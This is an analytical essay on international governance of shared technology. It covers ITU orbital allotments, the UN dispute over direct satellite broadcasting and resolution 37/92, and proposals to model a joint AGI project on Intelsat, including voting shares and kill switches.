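### From an allotment to a working satellite

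Each country's allotment consists of a nominal orbital position, a service area that covers its national territory, and 800 MHz of spectrum in each direction. Of the 800 MHz, 300 MHz is in bands between 4.5 and 7.025 GHz and 500 MHz is in bands between 10.7 and 13.25 GHz.

The position was "nominal" because it could be moved to meet other countries' needs. The 1988 rules allowed a shift of up to 10 degrees either way before the owner began designing a satellite, and up to 5 degrees during the design. The position became fixed only when the satellite was operating. This flexibility was a concession to the richer countries. A country with no satellite plans was therefore guaranteed a place somewhere in a 20-degree arc.

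Suppose the Kenyan company in the earlier example decides to use Kenya's allotment instead of joining the queue. ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan* (2020) sets out the procedure, which turns an "allotment" to a country into an "assignment" to a particular network:

- Between eight and two years before the satellite is due to enter service, Kenya sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau its technical details.
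- The Bureau calculates whether the satellite would disturb other countries' allotments or any network ahead of it, and publishes the names of the countries affected.
- Those countries have four months to comment. Silence counts as refusal at first, but Kenya can ask the Bureau to send a reminder. A country that ignores the reminder for 30 days has legally agreed.
- Kenya submits its final design, and the Bureau enters the network in a list that protects it against later applicants.
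- Kenya registers the network in the Master Register and puts a satellite in position for 90 days.

If Kenya keeps to the design the planners assumed, it should have little to negotiate. Many delegates in 1988 had expected no negotiation at all, and were dismayed to learn in the final weeks that two satellites could both conform to the plan and still interfere with each other. A television signal concentrates its power more than a telephone signal does, and can disrupt a weaker signal on the same frequency from a neighbouring satellite. The solution was to put the concentrated signals in the upper 60% of each band and the others in the lower 40%, and a country that does this avoids the extra negotiation.

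The table compares an allotment with an ordinary claim.

| | Ordinary filing | Allotment |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Date of filing | Membership of the ITU |
| Time limit for use | 7 years | 8 years after applying to use it |
| If the country misses the limit | It loses its place | It gets the allotment back |
| Area served | Whatever the filer can coordinate | National territory |

Kenya can therefore try again after a failure without going to the back of a queue. But the limit on coverage is a serious drawback, because a satellite that serves only Kenya has only Kenyan customers to pay for it. An allotment for national coverage also offers little to foreign companies like those that leased Tonga's positions.

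In 1988, developing countries insisted on a right to combine their allotments into a shared system for neighbouring countries, because few of them expected to launch a satellite alone. A country's own allotment is normally suspended while it takes part in such a system.

### Later filings and the repair of 2019

The ITU's guide gives no total for the allotments that countries have turned into working networks. But it shows that, three decades after the plan, members still saw a need to design a special procedure for countries that had never entered, or applied to enter, a network in the planned bands.

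Other governments can use the same bands for "additional systems", which do not come from an allotment. Under the 1988 rules, a government generally had to use its allotment first, or show that the allotment could not meet its needs, and could serve only its own territory unless others agreed. Members rewrote the procedures in 2007, and a government can now apply for an additional system and keep its allotment. Because the Bureau handles applications in order of receipt and each successful network gains protection against later ones, a queue has formed in the bands that members set aside for countries unable to compete in one.

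Additional systems can reduce the value of an unused allotment in two ways, one of which is interference. The Bureau checks each new network against every allotment, but it treats an allotment as affected only if the network fails both a test of the signal-to-interference ratio and a test of the unwanted signal's power. It then updates the figures it uses to judge the next applicant, so small permitted increases in interference can accumulate. The target for the overall signal-to-interference ratio has also fallen from 26 decibels to 21, which allows about three times as much interference. The ITU presents its revisions of the technical criteria as a response to better technology, so the lower target does not necessarily mean worse service.

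A country that leaves its allotment idle also loses room to change the design. The plan protects the allotment only with the characteristics the planners gave it. If Kenya wants a more powerful satellite or a different antenna, it must negotiate with the countries whose networks arrived while its allotment was idle. New members of the ITU have an even weaker guarantee. The Bureau considers a new member's request for an allotment ahead of other waiting applications, but if the orbit is crowded, the country may have to accept more interference than the plan's standard allows.

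In 2019 members adopted Resolution 170 to help with these problems. The resolution lets a country apply for a network beyond its original allotment, and the Bureau uses more lenient tests to decide which other networks the new one affects. The new network must serve only the country's territory, or the territories of a named group of countries that apply together. Each country can use the procedure once, and only if it has no network in the planned bands and no application pending. These conditions direct the benefit to the latecomers members had designed the plan to help.

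The same conference made it easier for all applicants to enter the planned bands. The Bureau had examined interference in detail between satellites up to 10 degrees apart in the lower bands and 9 degrees apart in the higher ones, and the conference cut these distances to 7 and 6 degrees. This removed some unnecessary negotiations, but it also made room for more networks that a state must work around if it later uses its allotment.

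### Efficiency against fairness

Critics of planning had predicted idle positions and outdated technology, and they were partly right about the technology. Members updated the plan but did not make the major revision of its procedures until 19 years after adopting it, which is a long time in satellite engineering.

The charge of waste is weaker against the plan that members adopted. They reserved bands that communications satellites had barely begun to use, made room for systems already under way, and later let other operators in. Idle allotments still restrict every new network, which must avoid interfering with them, but far less than if members had divided up the older bands, as Algeria wanted.

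The plan's record on fairness is also mixed. It gives each country a claim that does not expire, which first come, first served does not. But it does not supply a satellite, a rocket or enough customers, and for many countries lacking those was a greater obstacle than lacking an orbital position. Smith, writing before the plan took effect, called the outcome a reasonable compromise and thought it gave developing countries the guarantee they had sought. He had advised a government that wanted to protect its existing satellites. He also criticised the original limits on additional systems as stricter than necessary. The need for Resolution 170 suggests that the later, looser rules gave latecomers too little protection.

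A reserved share would have been worth more if members had preserved some freedom to redesign it as technology changed. For example, they could have kept part of each band closed to additional systems until a certain number of countries had used their allotments. That would have left more capacity idle, and the satellite powers would probably have resisted it. The other remedy is to make small countries' satellites easier to finance. The provision that lets neighbours share a system does more to achieve this than giving each country a separate position.

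## The dispute over direct satellite broadcasting

In 1977, ITU members outside the Americas shared out channels for satellites that transmit television directly to homes. They did not settle whether a broadcaster could use such a satellite to reach viewers in another country without its government's permission, a political question that UN diplomats had been debating since the 1960s.

### Bypassing the national broadcaster

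Intelsat's early signals were too weak for household equipment to receive. A large earth station had to receive a foreign programme and a national broadcaster had to retransmit it, so a government could usually keep it off the air. A direct broadcasting satellite's signal is strong enough for a small dish on a house to receive. *Prior Consent or the Free Flow of Information over International Satellite Radio* (Hagelin, 1981) estimated that one satellite could cover up to 40% of the Earth's surface, whereas a conventional station reached about 100 miles.

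For most of the dispute, this audience did not exist. In 1981 Doyle pointed out that no country had many home receivers. Each would cost $200 to $500 or more, even if made in runs of 50,000 to 100,000, so equipping a million homes would cost at least $200 million.

### The Soviet draft convention

The dispute began in 1966, according to *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (Malanczuk 1984), a study of the UN talks. Egypt wanted the Outer Space Treaty to ban direct television broadcasting until states had reached a separate agreement on it. The Soviet Union, France, India, Brazil and Mexico supported the ban, but the United States and Britain defeated it.

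In August 1972 the Soviet Union sent the UN a draft convention with much stricter terms:

- A state could broadcast to another country only with that country's express consent.
- Some content would be illegal, including propaganda for violence, pornography and interference in another state's internal affairs.
- A state would be responsible for every broadcast from its territory, including those of private companies.
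- A receiving state could use any means at its disposal against an illegal broadcast, even in outer space. Malanczuk points out that this would have justified destroying the satellite.

According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1870th Meeting* (1972), the Soviet delegate, Malik, presented the choice as one between law and "the monopoly of the strong". On 9 November the Assembly voted 102 to 1, with the United States opposed, to have its outer space committee, COPUOS, draw up legal principles. Six days later members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, voted 55 to 7, with 22 abstentions, to adopt a declaration calling for prior agreement between the sending and receiving states.

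Soviet officials privately explained a more practical worry. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 599 From the Mission to the United Nations* (1975) reports a conversation with the Soviet negotiator, Yuri Kolossov. He said his country planned its own direct broadcasting system within five to seven years and feared that foreigners would abuse it, as they had abused radio in the 1950s and 1960s. Jamming a satellite would be very expensive and difficult.

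In 1977 the Soviet Union offered to drop its list of forbidden content if other states accepted prior consent. This was a small concession, because a government that can refuse a whole channel has little need for rules on what the channel may show.

### The case for prior consent

The legal argument was based on sovereignty. Bulgaria's delegate reasoned that broadcasting to a country is an activity on its territory, and that no other state may act there without its permission.

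Developing countries were more concerned about culture and economic inequality. Many were new states still trying to build a national identity. They feared that advertisements and pictures of wealthy households would create expectations their economies could not meet. Colombia hoped satellites would help it fight illiteracy, but its delegate warned in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1871st Meeting* (1972) that satellites could also become "a new means of cultural penetration". Countries without satellites also gained little from an equal right to broadcast. Jakhu (1981) explained that former colonies had experienced the "free flow" of information as a one-way flow from their old rulers.

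Some rich countries shared part of this concern. Canada, which was worried about American television, joined Sweden in supporting a requirement for the receiving country's consent, without a code on content. The two also proposed that receiving countries help to produce the programmes.

In 1982, Ecuador's delegate used freedom of information to justify prior consultation. The delegate argued that freedom requires a choice, and that people flooded with foreign programmes could choose only to switch off their sets. The argument has some force if foreign channels take the audience and advertising that local ones need to survive. But a consent rule gives the choice to the government, not the viewer, and Malanczuk observes that many of the governments demanding such a rule already controlled their own media.

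### The case for free flow

The United States relied on Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which everyone may seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". It argued that if a broadcaster needed a foreign government's permission, that government could act as a censor. American officials also said that the First Amendment prevented them from accepting such a rule on behalf of private broadcasters.

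West Germany had a similar constitutional objection. It also had a more immediate reason to resist, because a consent rule would have let East Germany demand an end to satellite broadcasts from the West. Several Western governments also feared that a rule for satellites would become a precedent for other media.

Hagelin reports that a panel of the American Society of International Law doubted that states could agree on what the Soviet list of forbidden content meant. The panel also warned that if governments could refuse individual programmes, nobody would know how large an audience to expect, and few would invest in a satellite. But it criticised the American position too, arguing that the United States could be relaxed about foreign television because it had a strong domestic industry, the best satellites and an audience isolated by language.

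Hagelin added that the United States was demanding more freedom abroad than it allowed at home, where the FCC regulated broadcasters partly because frequencies were scarce. That makes the American position less consistent, though licensing a station differs considerably from letting a foreign government exclude it.

### Spillover and the 1977 plan

ITU members had already restricted foreign broadcasts without settling the dispute. A rule adopted in 1971 required the designers of a broadcasting satellite to use all available technical means to reduce its radiation over other countries as far as practicable, unless those countries agreed otherwise.

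In the 1975 conversation, the American delegate, Doyle, told Kolossov that a Soviet broadcast aimed at Australia without its agreement would break this rule. He conceded that a limited form of prior consent therefore existed. In the American view, however, a country could refuse consent only because of radio interference, not because it disliked the programmes.

The 1977 plan made the restriction much more concrete, because it gave countries channels and orbital positions for national service. Hagelin counted only nine states that reserved channels for international service: the five Nordic countries, Tunisia, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the Vatican. Britain then proposed ending the UN talks, since aiming a satellite at another country without its agreement now breached ITU obligations and was nearly impossible in practice. The United States and West Germany agreed, but most states wanted rules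 on more than interference.

The plan left a gap because a satellite beam cannot stop exactly at a border, and the ITU allowed unavoidable spillover without the neighbour's consent. Malanczuk interpreted this as applying even when the broadcaster made programmes specifically for viewers across the border. Better antennas also widened the area in which people could receive a signal. In 1983 the European Commission expected some national satellites to have more potential viewers outside their intended area than inside it.

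Spillover also tested Western governments' commitment to the free flow of information. West Germany defended that principle at the UN, but at the 1977 conference it refused to let Luxembourg have a larger service area.

### Resolution 37/92

In 1981 Canada and Brazil presented a draft on behalf of 16 states. It had no list of forbidden content, but it kept state responsibility and, in substance, prior consent. Western governments preferred a Swedish draft with weaker wording, in which states "should" reach agreement first. Greece suggested requiring agreements only where international law already did. American officials hinted that this might break the deadlock, but the West German delegation had instructions to reject it.

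By November 1982 West Germany was ready to accept a new Swedish compromise, but this time the developing and socialist countries refused. The sponsors of the Canadian-Brazilian text then put their text to a vote, abandoning COPUOS's practice of consensus for the first time, and Canada withdrew its sponsorship in protest.

The Assembly adopted the text on 10 December 1982 as resolution 37/92. The main rules in the UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982) are:

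- States bear international responsibility for direct television broadcasting by anyone under their jurisdiction.
- A state planning an international service must notify the intended receiving states without delay and consult any that ask.
- The service may begin only after this, and "on the basis of agreements and/or arrangements" that conform to ITU rules and to the principles.
- Only ITU rules apply to unavoidable spillover.

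If an American company wanted to broadcast a Spanish-language channel to homes in Mexico, the United States would have to notify Mexico, consult it on request and reach an agreement with it before the service began. If the company aimed its beam at Texas instead, and people in northern Mexico picked up the edge of the signal, Mexico could rely only on the ITU's rules.

The principles do not contain the words "prior consent", and their supporters disagreed about whether they had secured a consent requirement. Mexico made its vote conditional on the text being read to require prior agreement. Chile regretted that the negotiators had failed to establish the requirement clearly.

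The UN General Assembly's *100th Plenary Meeting* (1982) records 107 votes for the resolution, 13 against and 13 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan and Italy. Several abstainers, including Canada, New Zealand and Austria, objected mainly to the loss of consensus. France could have accepted the text with a reservation about state responsibility, but its delegate warned that governments would pay less attention to a resolution adopted without consensus. Colombia's delegate replied that consensus must not become a means of veto.

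### Why the resolution had little effect

The French warning proved correct. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and a majority cannot use one to impose duties on states that reject it. Soviet officials apparently thought the resolution would justify action against unauthorised broadcasts. Malanczuk disagreed, because a receiving state could still do only what existing law allowed. He expected the resolution to matter more as a political precedent in disputes about other media.

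A treaty would have been binding, but only on states that joined it, and the United States could have stayed out. Governments had already tried a treaty for radio. Czechoslovakia's delegate recalled in 1972 that his country had not ratified a 1936 convention on peaceful broadcasting because it had to defend itself against broadcasts from Nazi Germany.

The resolution also did not apply to spillover, the kind of foreign television that viewers were most likely to receive. Broadcasters did not have to use the frequencies in the 1977 plan. In 1988 the Luxembourg company SES, which later bought Intelsat, launched its first Astra satellite. It used frequencies outside the plan to carry channels to homes across much of Western Europe.

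### The new information order and UNESCO

Developing countries saw satellite broadcasting as part of a larger problem. During the 1970s they called for a New World Information and Communication Order, a loosely defined programme to give them better communications and more influence over international news. According to McPhail's *Electronic Colonialism* (1987), the two main concerns behind it were the dominance of four Western news agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Agence France-Presse and Reuters) and new technology, especially direct broadcasting satellites.

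UNESCO became the centre of this campaign. A commission led by the Irish diplomat Seán MacBride published its report, *Many Voices, One World*, in 1980. Western governments acknowledged the imbalance and offered aid for media development, but they opposed controls on journalists.

States found general language about the new order easier to accept than a rule that might stop a broadcast. On the same afternoon as the divided satellite vote, the Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution welcoming a UNESCO report on establishing the new order.

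The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, which cost the agency about a quarter of its budget, and Britain left a year later. Both considered the information campaign a threat to press freedom. The United States also complained of bad management and a general hostility to the West. The satellite resolution was probably a minor reason for the US withdrawal, since it came from the General Assembly rather than UNESCO.

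### Was the forum at fault?

In *Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues on AI*, Schoemaker (2026) argues that current disputes about AI and digital sovereignty repeat the one over satellite broadcasting. A few American and Chinese companies control cloud computing, the leading AI models and the data used to train them, much as a few news agencies once dominated international news. Countries that depend on these companies demand more sovereignty, and critics reply that sovereignty is an excuse for censorship.

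Schoemaker attributes the failure of the new information order first to the distribution of power. The Reagan administration sided with American media companies that stood to lose from regulation. But Schoemaker also blames reliance on a single forum of governments, which powerful interests could capture or abandon. The article proposes a range of forums, modelled on a UN working group on data governance, in which companies, technical experts and civil society take part alongside governments. It also calls for a citizens' track at the AI summit planned for Switzerland in 2027.

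Reliance on a single forum explains UNESCO's difficulties better than it explains the dispute over satellite broadcasting. Governments debated satellite broadcasting in COPUOS, the General Assembly, UNESCO and the ITU, and still did not agree on consent.

The differences between those forums do support part of Schoemaker's case. Largely the same states, with the same unequal resources, produced a binding plan in the ITU and an ineffective resolution in the Assembly. ITU delegates could limit foreign broadcasts by discussing beams and interference, without having to agree about censorship. But they also had a stronger reason to reach a deal, because interference could ruin everyone's signals, while the United States had nothing comparable to gain from a rule on consent.

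Procedure mattered in 1982 as well. If the sponsors had kept negotiating, they might have won over France, Canada and several other countries. They would probably have had to accept something like the Greek wording, under which states would have needed consent only where the law already required it. More governments would have supported that text, but it would have changed the law less.

Power therefore explains more of the outcome than the forum does. The United States had voted alone in 1972, long before Reagan took office, and no majority could make it accept a consent rule. West Germany and Sweden both cited constitutional protections for the media, so other Western governments' objections were not simply a defence of media companies either. Bringing companies into the talks would have included the American broadcasters but would not have given developing countries satellites. The working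 group on data governance was still debating what digital sovereignty meant when Schoemaker wrote, so it is not yet evidence that a broader forum gets better results.

The parallel with AI is also weaker technically. Engineers could narrow a satellite's beam, which allowed states to settle much of the dispute without agreeing on principles. That solution isn't available for AI services delivered over the internet. But a government can block such a service or set conditions for selling it, so countries that import AI may have more leverage than those that feared foreign television.

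## The proposal for an Intelsat for AGI

Arguments about AI and national sovereignty mostly concern the terms on which countries use systems that foreign companies built. A more ambitious proposal is for governments to build and own the most capable system together, as Intelsat's members did with satellites.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar made the case in March 2025, in the paper on Intelsat published by Forethought, a research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match the best human performers at nearly every kind of mental work with economic value. Their argument has four main premises:

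- People will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, but it will also affect the balance of power between states. Communications satellites had the same combination.
- Intelsat shows that several countries can jointly build such a technology and achieve what they set out to do.
- The United States gained more by sharing the system than it would have gained alone, and so did its allies.
- Weighted votes, a small group of founders and interim terms made it possible to reach agreement within two years.

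MacAskill and Hadshar conclude only that Intelsat is one of the models worth considering for a joint AGI project. They leave open whether governments should create such a project. In January 2026, MacAskill tentatively recommended one and drafted a treaty for it.

### How far the record supports the argument

Satellites had both commercial and strategic value, but governments could largely separate the two. The armed forces built their own classified satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information about them. Governments could not do the same with a general AI system, because a model that helps design a medicine may also help plan a cyberattack.

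Intelsat proves that a joint project of this kind can succeed, but one success cannot show that another is likely, especially when the case drew attention because it succeeded. Inmarsat also succeeded, but Aerosat, which involved many of the same governments, failed.

Intelsat's members mainly bought and operated technology that American companies had largely developed by 1964. The members of an AGI project would have to pay for research with an uncertain result. Aerosat may be the closer parallel in this respect, since its partners had to finance new satellites long before they could expect any revenue.

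Forethought stresses that the United States had the technology and money to build a satellite system alone, and committed itself to a joint one without serious foreign pressure. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it needed foreign earth stations and the ITU's agreement on frequencies to provide the service. It therefore shared a system that was of little use without partners, and it kept 61% of the votes. An American company can train an AI model and sell it at home without any such partner. Intelsat is evidence that a leading state will share when it needs something from others, so the argument for an Intelsat for AGI depends on what the United States now needs from other countries.

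The premise about speed has the most support. American officials were in a hurry, negotiated with few countries, and postponed the hardest questions. They also wanted an agreement before new Atlantic cables, planned for 1966, could weaken the business case. They pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites wherever practicable.

But the 1964 agreement was reached quickly partly because it was temporary, and the permanent one took 27 months to negotiate. Global coverage came eight years after Kennedy first publicly committed to a world system. Forethought thinks speed would matter because AGI might arrive within five years. A new project would have to move faster than Intelsat did, and could save time by hiring existing AI companies.

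MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that a joint project can steer how a technology develops. They credit the American government with choosing geostationary satellites over AT&T's medium-orbit design, and hope that a joint AI project could use funding, guaranteed purchases and prohibitions to favour safe applications. The satellite example supports their argument less than it appears to, because private carriers would probably have made the same switch eventually.

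### MacAskill's design

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out a detailed plan so that others can criticise it, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. His first aim is political feasibility. His second is at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that the developers can pause, even if only for a few months, if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling the result, give outsiders enough benefits that they do not steal the technology or race to match it, and avoid permanent decisions.

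A group of democracies would first form a coalition, as the Europeans did in 1964, and then negotiate with the United States. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. MacAskill chose the other four for their importance to the supply of advanced chips.

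| Holder | Equity (%) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
| States in good standing | 10 | Not specified |
| Later buyers | 23 | Countries only |

Half of the 10% would go to states in good standing in equal amounts, and half in proportion to population. The later buyers could include other governments, companies and individuals. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. The other main terms are as follows:

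- Members would not allow anyone to train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. They would also accept oversight to ensure that any approved outside model could not do much to automate AI research.
- The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models.
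- Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres.
- If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.
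- A non-member would be in good standing if it had not trained a model above the limit without permission or attacked a member. It could buy access to some models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. They would cut other countries off from all AI-related trade.
- The terms would be interim. Members would make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

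MacAskill's summary describes the limit on training as a ban, but the draft treaty allows exceptions. A company could keep building large models for customers if the project approved them. Members could also change the limit, and would have to lower it as training methods improved. If a new method made training ten times more efficient, a run of 10²⁶ operations could produce what had once required 10²⁷.

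The project would cost far more than anything in the satellite cases. Intelsat's founders had expected to spend $200 million, while MacAskill cites a trend under which the largest training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project had to raise $1 trillion and states in good standing received their 10% free, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the other eight founders $167 billion and the later buyers $256 billion.

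### Who could make a major decision

With 52% of the equity, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Major decisions include choosing the company that develops AGI, setting limits on the values it builds into the AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, excluding a would-be member and amending the treaty.

How much this restrains the United States depends on which shares carry votes. Companies and individuals would have no votes. MacAskill does not specify whether the 10% for states in good standing carries votes. Votes are supposed to follow equity, which suggests that it does, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members have. The table shows the possibilities, counting each percentage point of equity as one vote.

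| Shares that vote | Total votes | Two-thirds | American share | Extra votes the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 66.7 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 for states in good standing | 90 | 60.0 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 51.3 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 44.7 | 77.6% | None |

If all the shares voted, the United States would need almost all of the other founders' 15 points, or some support from non-founders. Together, the founders would have 67 points, just enough to outvote everyone else. But if companies bought all 23 points on sale, the United States would have two-thirds of the vote by itself.

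The project would probably start in that position, because it would sell the 23 points in stages and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. The members would therefore choose a developer and settle the system's basic values when the United States was least constrained. To bring the American share below two-thirds, other countries would have to buy slightly more than 1 point if states in good standing could vote, or more than 11 if those states could not.

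MacAskill's summary includes a second safeguard, missing from the draft treaty, that would also require two-thirds of the nine founders to agree to a major decision. The United States would therefore need the support of five other founders. The Five Eyes countries together would have only five of the six votes required. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could together block a decision, which they could not do under the treaty text if only the founders' shares were counted.

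Adding this safeguard to the treaty would make a large difference. Another solution is to require a fixed number of votes beyond those of the largest member, as Intelsat's founders did in 1964. Comsat could never supply those additional votes itself, and the United States could not supply them in an Intelsat for AGI, however many shares companies bought.

The list of major decisions also leaves out the budget, the choice of director and the use of a model inside the project before deployment. Adopting a policy on how to develop more powerful models safely would require two-thirds of the votes, and that policy could cover internal use. Without such a provision, the United States could decide alone to use an unreleased model to speed up AI research.

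### What the allies could offer or withhold

MacAskill thinks the United States might accept these terms because it would largely control a monopoly while others shared the cost. Some foreign researchers might refuse to work for a purely American project but agree to join an international one. The founders could also give the project first claim on scarce chips.

US allies could also apply pressure. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's lithography machines, which chip factories need. Allies could close their markets to American AI or start a joint rival, as European countries did in aviation with Airbus. MacAskill even mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

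Control over chip supply would give the allies more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964. Forethought expects this to make a deal more attractive to Washington, but also to slow the talks, because allies with more leverage can hold out for better terms. That leverage would shrink if the United States built its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to develop AGI.

Taiwan would not be a founder, even though the Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips that the United States cannot currently replace. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to make Chinese membership more likely, and suggests that it might buy equity at a reduced price in exchange for providing chip factories. Leaving Taiwan out is awkward because it would exclude one of the most important suppliers from the group that is supposed to restrain the United States.

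The United States also has other ways to organise its suppliers. In June 2026 it announced initiatives to expand Pax Silica, a group of allies working with it on AI (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). If arrangements like this secure enough chips, the United States will have less reason to offer its allies votes.

Whether the United States would agree to a joint project depends heavily on what its leaders expect from AI. If they think it will be about as important as electricity, sharing the cost will be a major attraction, and allies are unlikely to make extreme threats. If they expect AI to improve itself explosively, other countries may fear losing all their power and take much greater risks to prevent that. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in the second situation, but he considers the first situation more probable. Believing that AGI will be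 overwhelmingly powerful also makes sole control more tempting, however, so this belief could push the United States either towards a joint project or away from one.

### Military value and leaks

Forethought accepts that AGI will be more important militarily than communications satellites. It suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes, or giving only the founders full access to the technology. MacAskill's later design adds four countries to the founding members, which improves the supply of chips but gives up some of the protection of a smaller group.

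Military value also gives the United States a reason to break the agreement once the project succeeds. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a precedent. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate fully on atomic energy, including after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain and Canada off from the technology they had helped to develop, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. The paper adds that even a treaty approved by the Senate would be vulnerable, because Congress could override it with a later law and the other countries would have no remedy in American courts.

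MacAskill proposes kill switches and divided weights to guard against this danger, but he does not settle how many founders must agree to use a kill switch. If any founder could act alone, New Zealand could stop a trillion-dollar project. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block its use.

Bostrom describes a solution between these extremes. Each participating country would regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. No country could stop the work alone, but a group of them could. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject shared kill switches and offers a weaker version in which each founding member would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

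Dividing the weights would protect a model in storage. But a data centre needs usable weights to run the model, so whoever controls the building may be able to copy them unless the hardware prevents it.

More partners would also create more opportunities for leaks. Supporters reply that the project could limit its membership, impose strict security on contractors and share some information without sharing the models. They add that countries with a stake in the project would have less reason to build or release a rival model. These are reasonable answers, and government security might be better than companies' current security. Intelsat offers little evidence either way, because its members wanted some of the technology to spread.

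### Concentrated power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) explains how a successful project might acquire more power than its founders intended. Suppose the developers can make AGI follow instructions, and the project's board decides the instructions. If the AGI can also do AI research, it might soon produce far more capable systems. The board could then automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up, which would make the board in effect a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative, but they do not think the evidence rules it out.

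The proposal calls for several democracies to control the project, so that the others could resist if one government became authoritarian. It also favors a coalition of democracies over a worldwide vote. The reason given is that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from there to 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures diversity of opinion and does not explain why the billions of people left out should accept the board's authority.

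A single project would also create the concentration of power that its rules are supposed to control. If several companies competed, none of them might ever become that powerful. The case for one project therefore depends on the belief that one developer would get far ahead anyway, or that competition is too dangerous because no company can pause without falling behind. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI's self-improvement will be fairly modest, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI reliably do what it should.

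### Private laboratories

In the early 1960s the American government could have stopped a private satellite system by refusing to launch it. AI companies are less dependent on the state. Forethought observes that AGI development is mainly commercial and that nearly all the specialised chips are privately owned. A government could regulate these companies or take them over, but it would need their staff to continue the work. Bostrom doubts that the companies would prefer contracts from an international project to pursuing AGI on their own.

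Bostrom's alternative is to leave development with one or more companies and let investors anywhere in the world buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies and give stronger guarantees that it would not seize them. Private investors would provide the money, and nobody would have to wait for a treaty. Foreign shareholders in an American company could also rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. Bostrom thinks this protection may be more dependable than an international agreement.

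He concedes that an intergovernmental project might seem more legitimate, and that foreign governments would dislike paying American tax on their share of the profits. His model would be easier to start because it resembles the present arrangement. But a shareholding would give little protection to an ally worried mainly about security, since the American government could still restrict sales of the best systems. Under an Intelsat for AGI, an ally could have a vote on deployment, though it would have little effect if the United States held two-thirds of the votes.

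American policy in late 2026 was much closer to Bostrom's model. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the White House had an accord with six leading AI developers and might let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that three of the largest developers were already planning one, modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Neither plan would transfer ownership to governments.

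### China

MacAskill assumes that the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder of his project, though China could still buy shares. Even if China bought all 23 points on sale, it could not block a major decision that the founders supported. It would also have to submit its largest training runs for approval. Soviet officials objected to a similar imbalance of votes in Intelsat when their country had no communications satellite. China already has advanced AI developers, so it would have more to give up by joining than the Soviet Union did.

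If China stayed out and kept training large models, members would exclude it from AI-related trade. That might slow its progress, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that they had to win a race. Countries outside the project could still get AI from China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that China was already courting these countries with openly available AI in September 2026.

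The United States and China have begun to cooperate on a much smaller scale. At a summit that month they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and China's State Council called it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

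In November, just after the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The talks could help prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but they fall far short of shared ownership. The export limits suggest that Washington still wants to preserve its lead.

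### Interim terms and a growing lead

The Europeans accepted a junior position in Intelsat because they expected to be stronger when they renegotiated. With AGI, the leader's advantage might grow, since it could use each system to develop the next. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be unwilling to give up later influence in exchange for early control if it expects its dominance to increase.

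MacAskill's draft treaty has a deadline for definitive arrangements but no provision for what happens if members miss it. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force for three years after the target date. In the AGI project, the United States could block any new terms that required a two-thirds vote, because all the other shares total only 48 points, so it could keep the interim arrangement by refusing every alternative.

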